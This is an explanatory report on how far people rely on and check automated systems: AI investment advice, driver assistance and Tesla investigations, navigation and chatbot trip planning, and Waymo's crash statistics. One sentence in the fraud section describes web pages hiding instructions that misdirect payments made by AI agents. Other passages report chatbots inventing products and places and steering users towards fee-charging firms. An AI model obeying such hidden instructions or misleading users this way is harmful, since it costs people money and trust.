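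The gap in final holdings was 37% of the gap in recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. Suppose two groups each start with 55% of their pensions in shares, and an AI system recommends 80% to one group and 40% to the other. The recommendations are 40 percentage points apart, so the final holdings would be about 15 points apart (0.37 × 40 = 14.8). If everyone moved 37% of the way towards their recommendation, the first group would end with about 64% in shares and the second with about 49%. If shares then fell by 30%, the first group would lose about $4,400 more on each $100,000 of savings because it received different advice.

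Pass-through was 41% with an explanation and 32% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out that explanations raise pass-through by about 20 percentage points.

Following the advice changed how much risk people took, but neither recommendation improved their return per unit of risk detectably more than the other. Asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this moved 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have followed the advice less because they were overconfident, or they may have come to believe this afterwards to justify their choice.

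The 37% figure may understate how much people follow AI advice in everyday use. Participants had to type in 11 percentages that added up to 100, whereas an app can let users accept the whole portfolio with one button. They also saw one fixed recommendation and could not ask questions. But people may be more careful with their own savings than with an imaginary balance. The recommendations came from 2024 models, but the models' age matters less here than in a test of advice quality, because the experiment measured how people respond to a given portfolio.

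### Why the source matters

People respond to both the advice and who seems to be giving it. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) compared investment suggestions from an AI system, a human and a human using AI, and participants followed the human using AI most closely. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment with customers of a European savings bank, found that customers benefited from having a banker involved largely because the banker's involvement made the advice more appealing.

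In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same financial recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. They showed them to 285 American adults with the source labelled correctly, labelled wrongly or not labelled. The style affected people's judgements more broadly than the label did, and people preferred the planner's style even when no label named a planner. The study measured only what people said they would do. Any chatbot can write like a financial planner, so the style is not evidence that a qualified person has checked the advice.

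### Letting AI manage the money

Robo-advisers are an established way to hand investing over to software. They build a portfolio from a customer's answers to a questionnaire and then manage it automatically. Rossi and Utkus (2024), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that robo-advice improved diversification and returns after accounting for risk, especially for people whose savings had been poorly spread. Robo-advisers usually choose from a small range of funds, which limits their mistakes in a way that may not hold for general-purpose agents.

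The danger of a newer product depends mainly on what it has permission to do. An assistant that can only read bank balances can give bad advice or leak private information, but it can't lose the money directly. One that prepares a trade or payment for approval gives the customer a chance to stop a mistake, while an agent that acts without approval does not.

Confirmation screens protect people only from mistakes they can recognise. A customer will probably notice a payment of $5,000 instead of $50, but probably won't notice that a fund is wrong for someone of their age. Limits on the amount, the payee or the type of investment protect better against errors that look reasonable, because they don't depend on the customer's judgement. Customers can still make bad investments within these limits, but a limit on the amount can keep those investments small.

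Keeping the final say may also worsen investors' results. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman (2026) of people using an AI-powered investment adviser. Users acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse results after accounting for risk. Their interventions may have caused this, for example if they sold after prices fell and missed the recovery. But users chose how often to intervene, so the link may have other explanations. Overconfident people may intervene more often and also choose riskier settings from the start, and poor results may prompt people to intervene.

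A company could distinguish between these explanations by making it slightly harder for a random group of customers to override the AI, then comparing their returns with other customers'. Until someone does, the finding is weak grounds for telling people not to override the AI. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes a study of robo-advice in which investors kept the final say, and full automation would have done only slightly better. If that holds more widely, people lose little by keeping control.

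### Mistakes that take years to appear

Bad financial advice can look good for a long time. Kotlikoff notes in *Beware of AI's Social Security "Advice"* that the monthly American state pension is 76% higher after inflation for people who start claiming at 70 instead of 62. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to take $1,000 a month from 62 instead of $1,760 from 70. By 70 she has received $96,000. Waiting would have paid her $760 more each month from then on, so claiming early leaves her better off until she is about 80 and a half, ignoring interest and tax. If she lives to 90, the advice will have cost her about $86,000, and she can no longer change the decision.

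Other mistakes go unnoticed. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that one of OpenAI's smaller open models misstated who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a British benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Someone who believed the model's answer would not apply for the benefit, so no unpaid bill or rejected form would alert them to the mistake.

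### Many people, similar advice

When millions of people consult the same few AI models, one mistake can reach all of them, whereas human advisers make different mistakes that partly cancel out across a population. *AI managed household portfolios* found that portfolios picked by AI were concentrated in large technology companies whose shares had been rising, and that media attention drove the choices. People who held such portfolios would all lose money at the same time if those shares fell.

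In Choukhmane and colleagues' study, the chatbot put most of its risky investments into diversified funds, which is more reassuring. The two studies' results may differ because one asked how to invest savings and the other asked for a winning portfolio. The advice also varies by chance. When Choi and colleagues asked the same question 100 times, the most common portfolio came up 32 times with one model and 16 times with the other.

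Frightening economic news could still lead many users to reduce their shares at the same time. In the life-cycle study, messages that mentioned economic conditions such as inflation or recession led to recommendations with about 2 percentage points less in shares. For one person that is a small, sensible precaution, but it would add to selling if millions of people acted on such advice at once. Nobody has yet shown that chatbot advice has moved a market.

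### Steering and fraud

People who ask about money are often about to spend it, which makes them valuable to advertisers. When Which? asked in 2025 how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees to file claims, as well as to the free government service. Which? had seen reports of such companies submitting fraudulent claims. In the 2026 test, Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a paid link to a cash buyer. Cash buyers often pay less than the open-market price.

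AI advice can steer people in a firm's favour even if the firm hasn't paid for advertising. Kotlikoff argues that investment firms encourage people to claim their state pension early because it keeps more money in the accounts on which the firms earn fees. A model trained on the firms' articles could repeat this bias. Choukhmane and colleagues found that Vanguard's products appeared in 7% of the chatbot's replies, while fewer than 3% of users had named any specific fund or share. This isn't evidence of payment, since low-cost funds are commonly recommended, but it shows how much business a model's usual recommendations could direct to one company.

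Fraudsters can exploit the same habits. In 2026 ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. If a criminal noticed that a chatbot kept inventing the same product, they could build a website to match it. Agents that read web pages and make payments add another weakness, because a page can contain hidden instructions that misdirect the money, and even a cautious customer may never see them.

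### How many people have lost money?

The most quoted figure on losses is weak evidence. PBS News' *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl sells access to human professionals, so it benefits when people distrust chatbots. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Gallup's data, because if 19% of all adults had lost money this way, they would outnumber the roughly 14% Gallup found had used AI for financial guidance in the past year. The two surveys may, however, define use differently or cover different periods.

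People may answer such a question honestly and still be wrong. Someone whose shares fell after a chatbot recommended them may blame the advice, although good investments also fall, and someone who missed a tax allowance may not know it. The question also leaves out gains, and what people would have lost by following a friend's tip instead. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), from the price comparison company Uswitch, has similar problems and combines financial losses with health scares. Bank and investment records from before and after people started using AI would be far better evidence, especially if researchers could compare them with the records of similar people who did not use it.

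## Do people check the systems that help them drive and find their way?

Many drivers pay less attention to the road as they get used to a car that steers and brakes for them, and some learn to satisfy the car's attention reminders without watching the road any more closely. The best evidence comes from small studies of older cars. Much less research has looked at whether people check AI routes and travel plans, and most of what we know comes from cases that ended badly.

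### Why watching is harder than driving

Driver assistance, also called partial automation, handles routine driving but leaves the driver to deal with its mistakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, describes how it works in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Cameras and other sensors keep the car in its lane at a chosen speed, slow it for other vehicles and speed it up again when the road clears. But the software can't handle many common situations, so the driver has to be ready to take over at any time.

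People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Watching a road is more interesting than watching a dial, but a driver whose car has steered well for months has good reason to expect it to keep doing so for the next minute.

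More reliable software can therefore make the driver less reliable. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver looks away 5% of the time. Over a million miles, the driver misses 50 of the 1,000 mistakes. A better version makes one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver looks away 30% of the time and misses 30 of the 100 mistakes. The car is safer, but by much less than the software has improved. If the driver looked away 60% of the time, they would miss 60 mistakes, more than with the worse software.

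### How a car checks its driver

Cars monitor drivers in two main ways. A sensor in the steering system can detect the slight twisting force (torque) of a hand on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. A camera facing the driver can track the head and eyes, but it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, and it may fail if something covers the lens.

A car that detects inattention usually shows a message first, then adds a sound and makes the warning more urgent. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may slow down and then temporarily lock the driver out of the system. To get IIHS's top rating for safeguards, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands and give both visual and audible warnings.

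In its first ratings of partial driving automation, published in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). The best system, Lexus's Teammate, was only marginal at monitoring the driver, as Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says* notes. Tesla's two systems scored poorly on five of the seven factors IIHS rated.

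In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS points out that in each category, at least one system did well, so manufacturers already knew how to fix each weakness. It also notes that the Tesla software it tested predated a December 2023 recall that added stronger warnings. The ratings cover particular models at one point in time, and they assess the safeguards, not how often the cars crash.

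### What drivers did over a month

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for four weeks and recorded how they behaved. The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* describes the designs of two of these studies. One used a 2017 Volvo S90 with the Pilot Assist system. The other used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, and its drivers had never used a Tesla before.

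Malay Mail (2024) reports that the 29 Volvo drivers were distracted for about 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check a phone or eat a sandwich while using it than while driving without it. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, some became more distracted as they grew comfortable with the system, while others were more distracted from the start.

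The 14 Tesla drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles, according to Fast Company Middle East. They took about three seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 300 feet. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating, and many soon learned how long they could wait between nudges. Autopilot measured attention by steering torque at the time, according to Quartz, so a nudge counted as attention whether or not the driver looked up.

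*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier IIHS study that also found that habits changed with practice. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

These studies were too small to measure crashes, and a modern camera would catch some of the behaviour they recorded. Drivers can probably learn which behaviour a camera doesn't flag, but they may not learn this as quickly as they learned to nudge a wheel. IIHS found that drivers were more inclined to stay active when the system let them share the steering than when it switched off as they touched the wheel.

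### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and warns that it can create new risks by letting drivers' attention wander. In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models and found no convincing benefit from partial automation.

A real benefit or harm could be hard to see in such records, because insurers know which cars have the feature but usually not whether the driver had it switched on. The same cars often have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not the car is steering itself. A buyer may therefore be right that a new car is safer than the old one but wrong to credit the steering. The records are good evidence against a large safety benefit across all driving, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the system is on.

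### What Tesla's names suggest

Tesla is the most closely studied case because it sold driver assistance under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), though neither made the car autonomous. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that the driver is always responsible, even if they use FSD on nearly every trip.

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. According to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website had also described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to stop using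 "Autopilot".

Tesla complied, as the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and in January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) notes that this steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which cost $99 a month. But in February Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). ArcaMax adds that the company wants to use both names again.

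Two other disputes had reached different stages by late 2026:

- **Europe:** Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October after Germany called the old name misleading, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.
- **Californian buyers:** A federal appeals court ruled in October that buyers could not sue as a group over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, because they might not all have seen it. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

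The names of driver-assistance systems seem to affect what people expect of them. In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of four other manufacturers' system names. The survey gave the names without the brands, so Tesla's reputation can't easily explain the gap. But the Volvo drivers also let their attention drift, even though their system had the modest name "Pilot Assist". A better name may correct a buyer's first impression, but it is unlikely to keep a driver alert after six months of uneventful commuting.

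Marketing can also appeal to the people least able to supervise the car. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promoted self-driving as safer mobility for older people. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that, under Tesla's fine print, the 93-year-old in its advertisement has to watch the road. Someone with slow reactions or poor eyesight might gain a lot from a car that drove itself, but with FSD that person still has to notice the software's mistakes and correct them in time.

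### The safety investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, investigates possible defects in stages. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, may move to a more detailed engineering analysis, and can end by seeking a recall. A software recall is usually an update sent over the internet.

The table shows four of its Tesla cases. The vehicle counts come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The crash counts come from PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA and Carrier Management (2025).

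| Suspected problem | Vehicles | Evidence reported | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot does too little to prevent misuse | 2,031,220 | At least 20 crashes after the recall update | 98.8% had the update by January; review of whether it worked apparently still open |
| FSD fails to warn drivers in glare, fog or dust | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 death | Engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall |
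| FSD breaks traffic laws, such as by running red lights | 2,882,566 | 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries | Preliminary evaluation, apparently still open |
| Cars brake unexpectedly | 695,000 | Low demonstrated hazard | Closed in July |

The Autopilot recall shows how hard it is to fix driver inattention with a software update. Tesla promised more prominent alerts, extra checks and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati. But Auto Dealer Today reports that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. When NHTSA tested the update with the cabin camera covered, it could not find a change in when the warnings began.

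Twenty crashes among two million updated cars do not show that the update failed, because some drivers will crash whatever the software does. The camera test is stronger evidence, since it checked directly whether a safeguard had changed. The 98.8% completion rate shows only that the cars received the update.

Drivers in the nine crashes in NHTSA's visibility investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene, according to *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter the agency sent to Tesla in July. Just Auto reports that in several crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

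Nine crashes is a small number for more than three million cars, but there may have been more. Electrek reports that NHTSA also suspected Tesla of under-reporting such crashes. Outsiders have trouble checking the count because parts of the federal records are blacked out. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in these records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

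A record that a driver-assistance system was on during a crash does not show that the system caused it, and the driver's account may be unreliable. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). NHTSA began an investigation. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the driver was later charged with manslaughter. Data from the car should help show what the software and the driver each did.

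### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla's figures make driver assistance look very safe. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology, compared with one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at about one crash for every 702,000 miles, roughly nine times the rate for Teslas using Autopilot.

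Much of the gap could exist even if Autopilot did not make driving safer. People use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose all drivers crash once every 3 million miles on motorways and once every 600,000 miles in cities, with or without assistance. If 90% of assisted miles but only 20% of other miles are on motorways, the assisted cars will crash once every 2.1 million miles and the others once every 714,000. Assistance appears to make driving three times as safe, although it has no effect in this example.

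Teslas are also newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old, and have better brakes and crash-avoidance features. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of these differences, but not the difference in roads.

Definitions of a crash also differ. Tesla counts those serious enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, whereas national statistics based on police reports include milder ones. In its letter, NHTSA uses a much broader definition, covering any impact that causes damage or injury. It also counts FSD as involved if the system was on at any point in the 15 seconds before the crash, while Tesla uses five seconds.

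Tesla has since published separate figures for FSD. In late 2025 it reported about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Because many people use FSD in cities, road type probably explains less of that gap. But the figures still measure the car and its driver together. Drivers improve the software's record when they take over before a crash, and they may switch it off when the road looks difficult.

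A fair comparison would use the same kinds of car, road, weather and driver, and count crashes the same way. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it doesn't ask for that mileage to be broken down by type of road. Until someone publishes that breakdown, Tesla's figures are consistent with a real benefit but can't show how large it is.

### How route apps send people the wrong way

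Far more people let software choose their route than let it steer, as EY's survey suggested. A route app treats the map as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, each with an estimated travel time. It then looks for the route with the lowest total:

total time = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

where each t is the expected time on one stretch. Real apps may also consider tolls, fuel use or a preference for simpler roads. Live data from phones and cars help the app to raise the estimate for a stretch when traffic slows.

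A navigation app can calculate a route correctly and still send drivers into danger if its map includes a road that doesn't exist. Suppose crossing a bridge takes 8 minutes and the way round takes 14. If the bridge collapses but stays on the map, the app will keep choosing it for everyone going that way. Traffic data may not reveal the mistake on a quiet road, where few phones cross the bridge even when it is open.

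Philip Paxson drowned in 2022 when he drove off a collapsed bridge at night in Hickory, North Carolina. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google Maps directed him there nine years after the collapse, even though local people had reported the error to Google. No barriers blocked the road. In November 2024, three men died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car fell from a bridge that floods had partly destroyed. They had reportedly been following Google Maps, and that road was not properly blocked either.

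Drivers normally check a route by looking through the windscreen, which works for a closed road in daylight but may not for a missing bridge at night. In both cases a barrier could have stopped the drivers despite the map's mistake, so it would be wrong to blame the deaths only on the app or the drivers' trust in it.

The best study of such accidents is *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), in which Lin, Kuehl and colleagues collected 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation technology. Missing information about the roads contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. The study helps explain what goes wrong but can't show how often, because journalists report deaths and ignore harmless errors and trips that go well. Serious incidents surely occur on a tiny share of trips. Errors that waste ten minutes must be much more common, but drivers often can't tell that another route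 would have been faster.

### When a chatbot plans the trip

A chatbot answering without a map or web search can invent a place, whereas a route app can usually only send someone to a place on its map. The chatbot produces names and details that fit the request, whether or not they are real. Connecting it to a map or web search should prevent many of these errors, but it can still repeat an old timetable or false information from a web page.

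In 2025 the BBC reported that a guide in Peru had met two tourists who planned to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. Humantay is a real mountain with a well-known lake, so a search for the name would have turned up convincing photographs. The guide warned that getting lost at high altitude without a phone signal could be fatal. The BBC also described a couple in Japan who were stranded on a mountain at sunset because ChatGPT had given them the wrong closing time for the cable car.

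Travellers have more time to catch these errors than drivers do. They can look for the exact place on a map and check the closing time with the cable car operator. Most probably check the flights and hotels, if only because they have to book them. A walk or a viewpoint needs no booking, so travellers can set off without finding out whether it exists.

It is unclear how often travel plans contain such mistakes. The BBC cited a survey in which about a third of people who had planned travel with AI said it had given them false information. Those errors could range from listing a closed café as open to recommending a canyon that doesn't exist, and the figure leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. As with health chatbots, checking a random sample of real answers would show how often they contain errors, but not how many people act on them.

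## How safe are driverless taxis, and who watches over them?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the driverless taxis with the best public safety record. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and a study by the insurers' research group IIHS supports this. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they prevent deaths. No other operator publishes enough data for outsiders to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers.

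### A passenger with nothing to do

Unlike someone using driver assistance, a passenger in a driverless taxi can't brake or correct a turn the software is about to get wrong. The passenger can ask the taxi to pull over or call the company's support line, but the only real decision is whether to get in, which depends on trusting the operator, its permit and its safety record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a passenger whose taxi had just run over a dog. The passenger called customer support and the police, and wrote online, "Crowd is gathering not sure what to do."

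Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### What remote staff can do

Waymo describes remote assistance as a way for its software to get information from a human agent in difficult or unusual situations. If a badly parked lorry blocks the lane, for example, the car slows or stops and sends the agent camera images and a question. The agent answers or suggests a way round. The car's software then decides whether to use the advice, and does all the steering and braking itself.

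A remote agent can't prevent a crash that is about to happen. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet a second. If the video takes 0.25 seconds to arrive and the agent takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 77 feet before the agent responds.

Remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance, is a different job with different risks. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), points out that American crash reports do not distinguish the two.

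Remote assistance provides human oversight only when the software flags a problem, because nobody watches every car continuously. Remote agents can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an agent a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, the agent answered no and the car drove past the bus.

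### When the car or the network fails

A driverless car has to be able to stop without help, usually by pulling over, but pulling over can do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year.

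A single fault can also stop many cars at once. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If each request for help took 30 seconds to answer, the agents could handle 140 a minute. That is plenty on a normal day, but if 1,000 cars needed help at once, the last would wait about seven minutes.

In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many cars first requested confirmation from an agent, and the backlog of requests left some cars blocking junctions. In March 2026, a system failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped at least 100 driverless taxis, some with passengers inside. The taxis were run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu.

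### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the safety regulator NHTSA, and counted them regardless of who was at fault. They then built a human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates:

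1. They kept only passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and left out motorways.
2. They counted vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's figures count each of its own vehicles, so the human figures must do the same.
3. They raised the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.
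4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

The result is a percentage reduction:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human crash rate)

Collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. Those that injured someone were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

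Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The table shows the main types of crash. Its ranges are calculated from the crash counts and allow only for chance, not for any uncertainty in the human figures.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
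|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% (90% to over 99%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

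In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Crashes in which another vehicle hit them from behind fell least, probably because careful driving does little to prevent these. They were only 40% less frequent than for human drivers, and that reduction could be due to chance.

Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with about 13 expected for human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant. They had 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected for human drivers. Because there were so few of these crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

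### Do driverless taxis prevent deaths?

Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Over the distance Waymo has covered, that rate would produce about three deaths:

271.3 million × (1.02 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 2.8

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of covering that distance without a death. Even a record with no deaths would therefore just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo taxi and other stopped vehicles, and one person died.

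The number of miles needed depends on how much safer the cars are. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive before a fleet no safer than human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well.

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Deaths expected at the US rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 294 million |
| 1 | 5 | 490 million |
| 6 | 12 | 1.2 billion |

Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would reach 490 million miles in the second half of 2027 and 1.2 billion around the end of 2030, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

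Teoh and colleagues' data give a closer benchmark than the national rate, which includes motorways and country roads. In the cities they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. They were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, so at most three were fatal. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so the lower count could be due to chance. Waymo also considers it too early to judge and does not report deaths separately.

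### Can the company's figures be trusted?

Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, and the company chose the method, but Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can check the calculations. Teoh and colleagues used a different method. They read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over 50 million miles and had 81% fewer injury crashes.

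The IIHS study is not completely independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Its judgements about the crash reports are also subjective, though it counted every "maybe" against Waymo, which made the result more cautious.

Insurance claims are another check, because people who want compensation have good reason to report a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. Waymo staff worked on this study too, with the insurer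 Swiss Re.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. The estimated number of injury crashes avoided would fall more sharply, from 841 to about 510. Waymo (2026) gives the higher figure as "at least 841 people", which makes an estimate sound like a minimum.

The choice of roads makes a larger difference, at least in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, or 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Teoh and colleagues' corrected figures almost match Waymo's benchmarks. The San Francisco gap probably exists because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. With a benchmark of 1.87,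 Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in the city would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth, because a taxi in the city centre meets more hazards than a car in the suburbs.

The comparison does not show how the cars perform in snow, because Waymo's five areas get hardly any. It also does not adjust for time of day, which may make Waymo look less safe than it is. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving at night, when crashes are more frequent.

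Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. But empty miles still add traffic. If half the miles are empty, carrying someone one mile takes two miles of driving, so the rate is 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles. That is still 64% below the rate for people driving themselves. However, a ride that replaces a walk or a bus journey adds driving that would not otherwise have happened.

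A running total can also hide a recent change. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled in the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Crash counts alone can make safety seem to worsen when it is improving. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell. Separate rates for each quarter would avoid both problems.

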